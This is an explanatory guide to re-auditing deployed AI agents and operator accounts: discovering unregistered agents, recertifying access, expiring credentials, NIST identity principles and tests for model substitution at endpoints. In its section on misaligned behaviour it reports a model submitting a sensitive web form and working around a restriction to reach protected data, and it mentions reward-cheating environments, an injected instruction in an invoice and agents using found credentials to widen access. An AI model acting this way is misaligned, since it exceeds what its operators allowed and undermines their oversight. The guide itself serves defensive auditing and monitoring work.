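# Re-auditing deployed AI agents and operator accounts

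## What re-auditing is and why growth makes it necessary

Re-auditing is the repeated checking of AI agents and customer accounts that are already in use. For example, a company deploys an agent in March after someone has checked its instructions and approved its access, and in June a reviewer checks it again to decide whether it should keep running. An AI company can do the same with the businesses that buy access to its models. Security departments have long reviewed employees' access rights this way. With agents, the new difficulties are that there can be very many of them, staff can quickly create more, and often nobody has a full list.

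### The terms

An *agent* is an AI model set up with instructions, tools and credentials so that it can take actions over many steps, such as reading a mailbox, querying a database, opening a ticket and checking the result. The credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that let it into other systems. An agent's *configuration* is the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and monitoring it runs with. An *instance* is one running copy. A customer-support agent might run as three instances at night and four hundred on a Monday morning, all with the same configuration.

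The difference matters for any count, because a reviewer who confirms the configuration has confirmed what all four hundred instances are authorised to do, but not what any of them did. Instances with identical settings meet different customers, web pages and error messages, and may act differently.

An *operator account* gives a business or developer access to an AI company's model, often to serve its own users. One account may support a hobby project or thousands of agents, and the AI company may know little about the shop, clinic or app using it.

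A *re-audit* is a repeated check of agents or accounts already in use, against a stated standard, that ends in a decision to keep, change or stop each one. Reviewers need the standard to settle disagreements about an agent, and without a decision the agent would continue unchanged whatever the check found. When a responsible person renews an agent's or account's permission to keep its access, this is usually called *recertification*. An audit's *validity period* is how long people may rely on its conclusion before someone has to renew it.

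Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a check with nearly all of these parts, although it covered training environments (sets of simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards) rather than agents. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month and wrote a specification that every environment had to meet. Its staff flagged over 10% of the environments in the production mix, for faults that ranged from broken tasks to rewards that a model could earn by cheating. They reinstated these environments only after repair, and each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could enter another training run. The 10% includes only the environments that the checks caught. Anthropic adds that human reviewers sometimes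 dismissed correct flags as false positives, and that other flawed environments were never detected.

### Evaluation before release, and monitoring afterwards

Before a model is released, evaluators give it a set of tasks and record what it can do and how it behaves. Customers then add their own instructions, tools and credentials, in combinations no evaluator has seen. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for treating a test of one part as a verdict on the whole. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, so isolated evaluations, however rigorous, cannot support every safety claim. They are writing about outside auditors who examine AI companies, but their reasoning also applies to the narrower job of a firm reviewing its own agents, because a model's good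 test score doesn't show whether the agent in the payroll department still needs permission to change salaries.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks" as developers adjust models and software and users change their habits. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when any of them fails.

Users let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, many of them with its coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users still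 paid attention, interrupting about 9% of work steps, against 5% for beginners. But if a manager approved the agent on the understanding that a person would confirm each action, that understanding now fails in a growing share of sessions, even though the agent's instructions and tools haven't changed.

Continuous monitoring is another distinct activity. A *monitor* is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads agents' actions or *transcripts* (the stored record of an agent's inputs, visible reasoning, tool calls and outputs) and flags suspect ones. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives Anthropic's own figures for August 2026. That month, a monitor screened every action on the company's most-used internal platform before the agent carried it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A separate system checks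 the record afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human.

None of those steps renews an agent's approval. An agent might sit unused after its owner leaves the company, while its password still opens the customer database. It could pass the monitor every day because it does nothing unusual. But a re-audit on a fixed date will not stop a harmful action that an agent takes a week earlier. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine periodic deep assessments of slow-moving matters such as governance, reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fast.

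### Unauthorised deployment, misaligned behaviour and misuse

People use "rogue agent" for several faults that have little in common, so an auditor who looks for only one can miss the others.

An *unauthorised deployment* is an agent or account that runs without valid approval, or outside its approved purpose, permissions or terms. For example, a clerk in an accounts department might build an agent that matches invoices to orders, without getting it approved or entered in a register. The agent is unauthorised even if it works correctly, touches nothing else and saves her an afternoon a week.

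Many other workers probably do what the clerk did. Semafor's *AI costs rising for businesses* cites a survey by Glean, an AI startup, of 6,000 full-time digital workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. More than half of the users who said that AI had improved their work were using unapproved tools, or approved tools in unapproved ways, and more than a third hid from their manager how much AI helped them. The survey covers AI tools in general, so it cannot be used to estimate the number of unregistered agents. But it suggests that breaking the rules and doing useful work often go together, so it is unwise to treat every unregistered agent as an attack.

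*Misaligned behaviour* means actions by a model that conflict with what its developer, operator or user intended, whether or not anyone approved the deployment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases. During the company's own testing and internal work, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In other cases it worked around a restriction to reach data protected by a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. They are interesting to an auditor because the problem was what the model did during work that the company itself had set up.

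*Misuse* occurs when a person uses a model for a prohibited purpose. Suppose a customer opens an operator account in the name of a marketing agency, passes the sign-up checks, and then has the model write messages that impersonate a bank to collect passwords. The model is doing what the customer told it to do, so making it more obedient would not prevent this.

These faults show up in different places. The invoice agent's transcripts, if anyone has them, would give a monitor no reason to raise an alert. Finding that fault requires comparing the list of approved agents with signs of agents actually running, such as logins, bills and network traffic. With the web form, the approval can be in order, and the evidence is a single action in a transcript, which only a reader who knows the limits of the task will recognise as a fault.

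The bogus agency can get past both of those checks. Its account is on the register, and the model's actions match its instructions, so a monitor that compares the two would not flag it. Detecting it requires looking at what the instructions ask for and who the customer really is, and sometimes at many requests together. No single check catches all three cases. A perfect inventory would catch only the clerk's agent, and a perfect search for disobedient models would catch only the web form. Even the right kind of check can fail on its first run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts that missed an incident, and the miss prompted a wider search of about 481 million.

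The categories partly overlap. The bogus agency has broken the terms on which it got its account, so the account is both an unauthorised deployment and a case of misuse. An unregistered agent can also misbehave. Auditors should record both faults in such cases, because fixing one may leave the other in place. For example, a misbehaving agent may continue to misbehave after it is registered.

### How many agents there are

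Published counts run from about a dozen agents per organisation to hundreds of thousands, partly because they count different things.

Microsoft is near the top of the range. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of agents across the company's own environment, from Microsoft 365 Copilot, SharePoint, Teams and several other platforms, some of them from outside suppliers. Microsoft is using its product Agent 365 to build a central inventory of agents already in use and to identify who owns them. It describes a registry that includes agents with a formal identity, agents that staff register themselves, and "shadow agents", which run without the knowledge of the people in charge. Elsewhere Microsoft calls the number of agents "a moving target". Microsoft has a commercial interest in how it describes the problem because it sells Agent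 365, but the figure for its own agents is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch because it reflects poorly on the company.

Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on its main internal platform. Anthropic introduced this count in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with other figures it plans to publish regularly. The count covers agents running at a given moment, so it is closer to a count of instances than of configurations, and it excludes agents on other platforms. No human reviewer could read all of the billion monitored decisions, which average more than a thousand a day per running agent if they came from these same agents.

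Surveys of ordinary companies report far fewer agents. Techzine's *Everyone works with AI agents, but who controls the agents?* cites a Salesforce and Deloitte survey of 1,050 IT decision-makers that found an average of 12 agents per enterprise, projected to reach 20 by 2027. Inc. Russia cites a Deloitte poll of 501 executives in which only about 15% reported large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, while 42% were still testing a small number. IT managers can only report the agents they know about, and many may count "our support agent" as one and omit agents that staff have built for themselves. Even so, a typical firm that reports 12 agents is unlikely to have 10,000. For now, the largest populations are at AI developers and very large companies. IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* describes "thousands of agents in some organizations".

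The growth rates are just as uneven. Assodigitale's *Agenti AI raddoppiati nelle aziende nell'ultimo anno, in alcuni settori triplicati* (2026) reports that among companies that had firmly adopted Salesforce's Agentforce platform, the average number of agents doubled in a year, and in consumer goods it nearly tripled. The research firm Gartner forecasts that large companies will go from about 15 agents each in 2025 to as many as 150,000 by 2028, according to InfoCom's *Η Gartner βλέπει εκρηκτική αύξηση των AI agents στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026). Steady growth to that upper limit would mean doubling about every 82 days for three years, much faster than the yearly doubling observed on Agentforce.

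Review capacity does not automatically grow with the number of agents, because a company can add agents in minutes but needs months to add people who can judge them. Anthropic says that by early April its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown the access controls and monitoring that companies traditionally rely on. Human code review also became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

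### An example with 10,000 agents

Some fixed numbers make the difficulty easier to see. Suppose that an invented organisation starts with 1,250 agents, that the number doubles every 30 days, and that nobody ever retires one. After *t* days it has

$$N(t) = 1250 \times 2^{t/30}$$

agents. On day 90 that makes 10,000. An agent here is one deployment that needs its own approval, however many instances of it are running.

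| Day | Agents in use | Added in the previous 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,250 | – |
| 30 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 60 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 90 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Suppose also that auditors checked every agent on day 0 and made no mistakes. By day 90, their audits cover at most 12.5% of the population, even if the original agents haven't changed. Half of the agents are less than 30 days old. A team that can audit the original 1,250 agents in 90 days checks about 14 a day, but by day 90 about 230 new agents arrive each day. The same team would need 720 days to check the 10,000 agents that exist on day 90.

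Of these 10,000 agents, 10 are wrongly deployed, meaning they have no valid approval or run outside what someone approved. The organisation doesn't know how many there are or which ones they are, and all ten may be doing useful work, like the clerk's invoice agent. If wrong deployments are spread evenly over agents of every age, about nine of the ten arrived after day 0, including about five in the last month. In practice, the spread may well be uneven. Hurried approvals would put more of them among the newest agents, but the oldest agents have had the most time to lose an owner or drift from their purpose.

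Doubling every 30 days is much faster than the growth on Salesforce's platform and faster than Gartner's upper limit implies. It is a deliberately severe case, but a firm that starts with few agents and lets every employee build them could keep up that pace for a few months.

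## Finding every deployed agent and confirming that it is authorised

An auditor can re-audit only the agents she knows about, and a register of approved agents leaves out those whose makers never asked for approval. Discovery means collecting the traces that agents leave when they run, working out which traces come from the same agent, and finding a person who will take responsibility for that agent.

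### Building the inventory

Auditors need records from several places because no single record covers every agent. If a salesperson switches on an agent inside a customer-management subscription, the agent runs on the supplier's servers and its traffic may never cross the company's network. If a developer runs an agent on her laptop under her own login, the identity system has no separate account for it.

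| Where to look | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity system | Accounts for programs; applications with permission to read mail or files | Agents that log in as a person |
| API keys | Who created each key, and when a program last used it | Several agents behind one key; keys from private accounts |
| Billing | Invoices from AI companies; expense claims for subscriptions | Free services; agents that come with other software |
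| Network traffic | Machines that regularly contact a model | Agents on a supplier's servers |
| Cloud accounts | Scheduled jobs and hosted agent services | Accounts outside the company's contract |
| Devices | Coding agents, local models and browser extensions | Private laptops and phones |

An API key is a long password that a program sends with each request to a model so that the AI company can charge the right account.

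The next step is to match records that describe the same agent. Suppose network logs show a server contacting a model at 2 a.m. every night. The AI company's console shows a key in use at those times, an invoice charges that key to the finance department, and the identity system shows a program's account opening the orders database from the same server. These four records almost certainly describe one agent.

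Auditors should match records first on identifiers that rarely coincide by chance, such as a key or an account number. They can use weaker evidence, such as activity on the same machine at the same hour, for what remains. An agent with three keys can look like three agents, and twenty agents sharing a key can look like one. Matching is even harder when an agent uses an employee's login, because often only the speed or hour of its actions shows that it is an agent. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a press release from a non-profit security body, 68% of surveyed organisations cannot clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

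Each agent then needs an owner. The obvious candidate is the person who created the credential, followed by whoever pays the bill and the team whose data the agent uses. Whoever is chosen has to accept the role, because a name copied from an old ticket may belong to someone who has left. If nobody comes forward, the auditor can suspend the agent's access and wait for a complaint. Before doing so, she should read its permissions and recent actions in case it runs something essential, such as payroll.

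Auditors should treat every unmatched record as a finding. A key that is in use but missing from the register may belong to an unauthorised deployment. A register entry with no activity may describe a retired agent whose password still works, or one that now runs somewhere the auditors haven't looked. A finding stays open until someone registers, changes or stops the agent.

### How often companies find agents they did not know about

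Searches like this often find agents that the organisation didn't know about. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Survey Reveals 82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January 2026 online survey of 418 IT and security professionals. 82% said that their organisation had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% said that this had happened several times. The agents were most often found in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%), followed by subscription software with built-in automation and workflows made by developers (40% each). Scripts leave traces on servers and laptops, but automation inside subscription software may leave only an invoice and the supplier's log.

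The answers don't support the headline's claim that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents, because respondents were reporting agents they had discovered during the year. A firm that found an agent in March and registered it in April may have no unknown agents left. Some of the other 18% may have found none because they never searched.

Another reason for caution is that the survey's sponsor, Token Security, sells software for discovering and controlling agents. It paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's analysts processed the answers. The answers are self-reported, and professionals who worry about agents may have been more likely to take part. The 82% cannot be converted into a share of agents, because one forgotten chatbot counts as much as a thousand unregistered agents with access to customer data.

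In the same survey, 68% were highly confident in their view of their agents, so at least half of all respondents must have been confident and also have found unknown agents within the year. This may be a contradiction, as the Alliance says, but a team that has just found thirty agents with a new search tool has some reason to feel more confident than before. Repeated discoveries are harder to reconcile with confidence, since they suggest that new agents are added faster than they are registered, or that each search covers only part of the company.

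### Estimating how many agents are on no list

A search that finds 9,200 agents doesn't show how many it missed. Auditors can estimate that number from the overlap between two incomplete lists, if they compiled the lists independently. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a later catch is marked. The formula is called the Lincoln–Petersen estimator.

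The invented organisation has 10,000 agents, but its auditors don't know that total. Its register lists 8,000. A separate search through network traffic and bills finds 6,000, and 4,800 of those are also in the register.

| | Found by the search | Not found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| In the register | 4,800 | 3,200 |
| Not in the register | 1,200 | unknown |

The register contains 4,800 of the 6,000 agents that the search found, or 80%. If the search was equally likely to find registered and unregistered agents, the register should contain about 80% of all agents too, and 8,000 is 80% of 10,000. In general, with $n_1$ agents on one list, $n_2$ on the other and $m$ on both,

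$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{8000 \times 6000}{4800} = 10{,}000.$$

Together the lists contain 8,000 + 6,000 − 4,800 = 9,200 different agents, which leaves 800 on neither. With numbers this large, the margin of error from chance is small, about 80 agents either way at 95% confidence.

The assumption behind the formula matters much more. Suppose employees run another 1,000 agents at home on private subscriptions. Nobody declared them, and neither their traffic nor their bills pass through the company, so they appear on neither list. All three counts stay the same, so the formula still gives 10,000, although there are now 11,000 agents and 1,800 are on neither list.

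The estimate is also too low when some agents are less likely than others to appear on either list. Suppose that half of the 10,000 agents come from the IT department and half from other staff. The register lists 90% of IT's agents and the search finds 80% of them, but the register lists only 50% of the other agents and the search finds 30%. Then the register has 7,000 agents, the search finds 5,500, and 4,350 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 8,850 agents, with 700 on neither list, when the true number on neither list is 1,850. If the auditors apply the formula to each half separately, they get the correct total of 5,000 for each. That works only if they know which trait makes agents hard to find, and it doesn't correct for agents that have no chance of appearing on a list.

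Poor matching instead makes the estimate too high. If the auditors fail to recognise 5% of the 4,800 agents on both lists, the formula gives about 10,500, and they will spend weeks looking for 500 agents that don't exist. They should also draw up both lists on the same day. A population that doubles every 30 days grows by about 18% in a week, and any agent created or deleted between the two lists will look like one that a list missed.

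Reviewers can build a better second list by choosing a few dozen teams at random and thoroughly checking their laptops, accounts and bills with the staff. They can then estimate the register's coverage from the share of agents they find that are already in it, even when the missing agents are missing for the same reason. This takes more work than querying network logs, and people can still hide an agent from the reviewers.

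Someone who skips approval probably also skips registration, and may pay with her own card, so the ten wrongly deployed agents are probably harder to find than the rest. If they were equally easy to find, only about one of them would be among the 800 agents on no list. If all ten are among the 800, the auditors could check all 9,200 listed agents perfectly and find none of the ten.

### What recertification must confirm

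Once an agent is on the list, a responsible person has to decide whether it may keep its access. Suppose, for example, that a search has found the clerk's invoice-matching agent and she now asks to keep it.

The reviewer first needs to identify the agent's owner, either the clerk or her manager, who must still work for the company, accept responsibility for what the agent does and know how to switch it off. The reviewer also needs a statement of the agent's purpose that is precise enough to compare with its recent actions. If the purpose is "Match supplier invoices to orders and report differences", the reviewer can tell from the logs whether the agent has taken on other work, such as paying invoices.

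The reviewer next checks the parts of the configuration. The approval should name an exact model version, since a name such as "latest" may refer to another model next month. To check the instructions, a program can compute a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters a single character, and compare it with the hash of the approved text. Tools need more care. Many agents connect to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, which lets an agent discover tools as well as use them, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). An agent can therefore gain tools without anyone editing its settings, so the reviewer should check what the connected services offer today, even if the original application listed only two tools.

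The reviewer compares the access an agent's credentials permit with the access it has used. If the invoice agent can read the whole finance drive but has opened only two folders in three months, she can limit its access to those two. A careful reviewer will ask about rare tasks first, since the agent might need a third folder at the end of the year. The approval also needs an expiry date, which depends on how fast agents change and go wrong, covered in a later section.

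Last, the reviewer confirms that a monitor works. She can have the agent attempt a harmless action that should trigger an alert, such as opening a decoy file, and check whether the alert reaches a person. A green light on a dashboard may show only that the monitoring program is running, even if nobody reads its alerts.

Companies seem to be better at reviewing and documenting agents than at retiring them. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 418 professionals, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 68% said that they review agents' permissions and 59% that they clearly document an agent's purpose. Only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retire them fully. The Alliance uses "retirement debt" to mean the build-up of agents that are no longer used but keep their permissions and credentials. To retire an agent properly, someone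 has to revoke its keys, delete its scheduled jobs, end its subscription and then try the old key to check that it no longer works.

### Why reviews built for employees fail

Most large companies already review their employees' permissions regularly. Every few months, a manager receives a list of her staff and their permissions and confirms or removes each item. The review depends on the personnel department's record of who joins, changes jobs and leaves.

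An agent usually has no manager, and no exit process prompts anyone to revoke its access when its task ends. Responsibility is often unclear even while the agent is running. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* covers another Alliance survey from January 2026, of 228 IT and security professionals. The survey found that agents were active in core systems at most organisations, but ownership of their logins and access was fragmented. If one department issues an agent's credentials and another writes its instructions, each can reasonably believe that the other is reviewing the agent.

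Many agents also run too briefly to appear in a review. An agent that starts at 10:05 to sort a batch of complaints and finishes at 10:40 will never be on a quarterly list, although it may have read thousands of customer records. For such agents, the reviewer has to check the configuration they start from and the rules on who may start them.

Inherited permissions are another weakness. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post on the blog of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is about agents' need for a strong identity system. According to a Japanese summary, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, the post warns about giving an agent all the permissions of the person it works for. An agent can quickly work across several tools and datasets, reach data that nobody meant it to have, or delete data and code. It may also find unsecured credentials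 and use them to extend its access. A manager who confirms that an agent "has the same access as Maria" is relying on an earlier judgement about Maria, who works at human speed and would probably ask before deleting a database.

Approval also becomes a habit. The NIST post compares frequent requests for approval with the login prompts that people learn to accept without reading. The post is about approving individual actions, but a manager who has to confirm 300 agents by Friday is in much the same position. At two minutes per agent, 10,000 agents would take 333 hours, and two minutes isn't enough to compare an agent's purpose with its log. The manager also has more reason to confirm than to refuse, because wrongly confirming an agent will probably have no effect that week, while wrongly refusing one will stop a colleague's work by Monday, and he will know she was responsible.

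### Credentials that expire

The alternative is to make agents stop by default. An agent receives a credential that works for an hour or a day. Before a program issues the next one, it checks that the agent's approval is still valid, that its owner still works for the company, that the instructions match the approved text and that the monitor passed a recent test. If any check fails, the agent loses access when the credential runs out. A forgotten agent will stop once its approval lapses, because nobody renews it. Reviewers can then spend their time on agents whose purpose, tools or permissions have changed.

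Many of the technical parts exist. Booth and colleagues, writing for a NIST centre that builds example security systems, list several standards that could be used. SPIFFE is a framework that gives running programs a cryptographic identity, so an agent can prove which program it is without a shared password. OAuth 2.0 defines how a service issues tokens, which are digital passes for particular kinds of access. SCIM provides a way to create, update and revoke an identity across many systems, which is useful when one agent has accounts in several of them. @IT also describes DPoP, which reduces the risk that someone else can use a stolen token, and an approach in which a person approves a "flight plan" of permitted actions in advance so that the agent doesn't have to ask at each step.

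This arrangement has limits. Automatic checks can confirm that an agent has an approved purpose, but not that the purpose still makes sense. If the program renews every credential whose form is complete, even an agent with hourly credentials has permanent access in practice. Some older systems accept only long-lived keys. A fault in the renewal system can stop thousands of legitimate agents at once, so its administrators will be tempted to keep an emergency key, which must itself be reviewed. Letting a credential expire also does not recover data that the agent has already copied.

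The most serious gap is the agents that discovery missed. An agent that runs under an employee's login or on a private subscription never has to go through the renewal system, so it keeps running. Expiring credentials can reduce the work of recertification, but a company still has to search for agents outside that system.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST, whose guidance many organisations use as a reference for security, began to apply its work on identity to agents in 2026. In a February concept paper, Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions, such as what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last for one task or permanently, and how to revoke an agent's keys. They also ask how to grant an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. They concentrate on agents inside a company, where the company has more control,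 and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

In August, Fisher warned in a post that companies are returning to poor practices, including shared credentials, static tokens, overly broad access and overuse of human approvals (quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*). In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

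*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. A record that the agent cannot alter should show what it did.

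The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, which helps against attacks in which someone with little authority tricks an agent that has more. For example, a supplier might hide an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to send the whole customer list. The agent may be fooled and try, but the attempt fails if a fixed rule outside the model controls who can open the list.

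These principles are not yet a finished standard that an auditor can test against. According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, and it plans demonstrations followed by a practical guide. The concept paper drew over 600 responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, still described the demonstration project as planned. A company that wants to recertify its agents today has to write its own standard, and the ten principles would be a sensible first draft.

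### Testing which model an endpoint serves

If another company runs the model, a reviewer can't confirm the model version by reading the settings. The agent sends requests to an endpoint, a network address that returns text. The contract and invoice name a model, but they don't prove which model produced the text. To save money, a provider might send some requests to a cheaper model or serve a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. Tests of the approved model may then not apply to the deployed agent.

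An auditor can test this by comparing samples of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the method on which most later work builds or improves. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers to each. She then measures how similar the answers are within each source and between the two:

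$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are answers from the trusted copy, $q$ and $q'$ are answers to the same prompt from the endpoint, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $k$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). If the same model wrote all the answers, those from different sources resemble each other as much as those from one source do, so $D$ is close to zero. To set a threshold for $D$, the auditor can repeatedly divide all the answers at random into two groups and recalculate it. She flags the endpoint if the original value is higher than 95% of the recalculated ones.

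The quality of such a test depends on its *sensitivity*, the share of bad cases it detects, and its *false-positive rate*, the share of acceptable cases it wrongly flags. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues' test had a median sensitivity of 77.4% to changes such as quantisation and hidden watermarks. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some of the 11 were further from the original than an entirely different model would have been.

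*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later reported less encouraging results for the same method. On smaller quantised models, the method's sensitivity was always below 20% and usually near 5%, which is what guessing would achieve. With larger models, it did no better than chance once the provider substituted 20% of requests at random. Different copies of one model could also produce quite different text, even at a reputable provider, because their software differed.

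Honest variation of this kind is the main obstacle. Providers choose their own settings for randomness, discourage repetition to different degrees, or add hidden default instructions, and all of this changes the text. If an auditor compares an endpoint with a single reference, she may accuse honest providers. If she widens her tolerance to cover every legitimate setting, she may miss real substitutions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address this by scoring every answer with the approved model itself:

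$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

For each token $t$, $s_t$ is how surprising that token is to the model, $H_t$ is the expected surprise and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the surprise. An honest provider's settings shift the scores of all answers together, so the method adjusts one setting, the temperature, until the scores centre on zero. Answers from another model still stand out individually. The auditor counts the answers with $z$ above 3 and compares the count with what the genuine model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

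This test's false-positive rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When a cheaper model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test's sensitivity was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. It was zero in the worst setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model on its developer's own platform, giving long answers, and even 400 requests didn't help. When Mei and colleagues left the settings that discourage repetition out of the calibration, the false-positive rate for the developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% on short answers. Auditors also need the model's weights, which most leading AI companies don't release. The earlier method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs them too. It uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic so that a dishonest provider can't recognise the test and answer it with the genuine model.

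*KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) requires access only to the official service. It tests models on obscure numerical facts for which the approved model gives the same answer each time, even if it is wrong, and other models tend to answer differently. The test caught all 155 substitutions by a model of similar or lower price and wrongly flagged none of 16 genuine endpoints. Zero out of 16 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 17%, although a later round of 28 produced no false alarms either. Testing GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tried, cost about $0.67 after the initial set-up.

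Fang and colleagues also ran rival tests on endpoints with varied instructions and settings. Gao and colleagues' test detected all 60 substitutions but also flagged 29 of 30 honest set-ups, so its alarms would have been almost useless to an auditor. Fang and colleagues were comparing these tests with their own method, so an independent repeat would be useful. But Mei and colleagues found a related problem. When they calibrated the older test to tolerate honest variation, it detected none of the 10% substitutions in their main comparison.

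A third approach is to request random numbers or strings from the endpoint, because models have characteristic biases when generating them. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) report an average sensitivity of 85% when a different model answers 30% of requests, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. These figures come from pairs of models that the method could already distinguish well enough. The method also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to real differences in quantisation and low-level software. A flag therefore shows that two endpoints differ, but someone still has to investigate the cause.

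Substitution seems to be common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that 11 of 24 such endpoints failed an identity test and another 3 deviated substantially. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 behaved like the much less prominent GLM-4. The overall rate may be too high, because the study used LLMmap, a tool that wrongly flagged 5 of 16 genuine endpoints in Fang and colleagues' comparison. Their own test flagged 7 of 28 reseller endpoints. Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally departs from its own stored answers 1.3% of the time, but at two resellers the figures were 13.4% and 43.8%, which is hard to explain by a difference in settings. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the test flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one.

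For recertification, the auditor should collect a reference sample when she approves the agent, and repeat the test through the same endpoint and account that the agent uses. If a company has 200 honest endpoints and its test has a 5% false-positive rate, each round will produce about ten false alarms, so she should repeat a failed test with fresh prompts and then ask the provider about quantisation, hidden instructions and recent updates. If the provider has an innocent explanation, she still has to decide whether the approval covers the model as it is now served. A pass is weaker evidence when the likely substitute is a close relative of the approved model. It is also weaker when a provider has trained a cheaper model to imitate the expected answers, and Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers have shown this is possible.

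## Re-verifying operator accounts

An operator account can pass every check when it opens and be controlled by someone else a month later. An AI company re-auditing these accounts has less information than a firm reviewing its own agents, because the people and programs behind each account belong to another organisation.

### What an AI company knows, and how it goes out of date

A business that opens an account may give its legal name, its address and the name of a responsible person. It supplies a payment card or bank account and may have to describe what it plans to build. Its requests come from network addresses that give a rough location. Once the account is active, the AI company can also see how many requests the business makes, at what hours and to which models. If the contract lets the AI company store the requests, it can see what they contain.

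Some of this information is updated automatically. Each request provides a current time and network address, and each monthly charge shows whether the card still works. But the legal name and declared use stay as the customer first entered them until someone asks for them again.

They can become wrong when the person who opened the account passes it on. In November 2026, Cheng investigated a trade in such accounts in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so brokers recruit people in Indonesia, where it does, to open accounts. One 24-year-old woman opened an account and bought a subscription with an email address and payment card from the brokers. She earned about a dollar and never learned who would use the account.

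Thieves can also take over an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a victim's API keys from its software suppliers and used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's real owner would have passed an identity check during those weeks.

Resellers, often called proxy services, open many accounts and pass other people's requests through them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-backed groups that used, or tried to use, software that registers accounts automatically or pools many accounts behind a single address. A reviewer may therefore not realize that hundreds of people are using what looks like one customer's account, or that a single customer controls hundreds of accounts.

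Ownership can be hidden too. Anthropic says that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, ran a proxy service through a shell company that doesn't disclose its parent. The shell's registration papers could still be genuine. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*, a policy in force since 12 November 2026 makes eligibility depend on who controls a business as well as where its users are. A takeover could therefore make a customer ineligible even if its name, payment card and traffic stayed the same.

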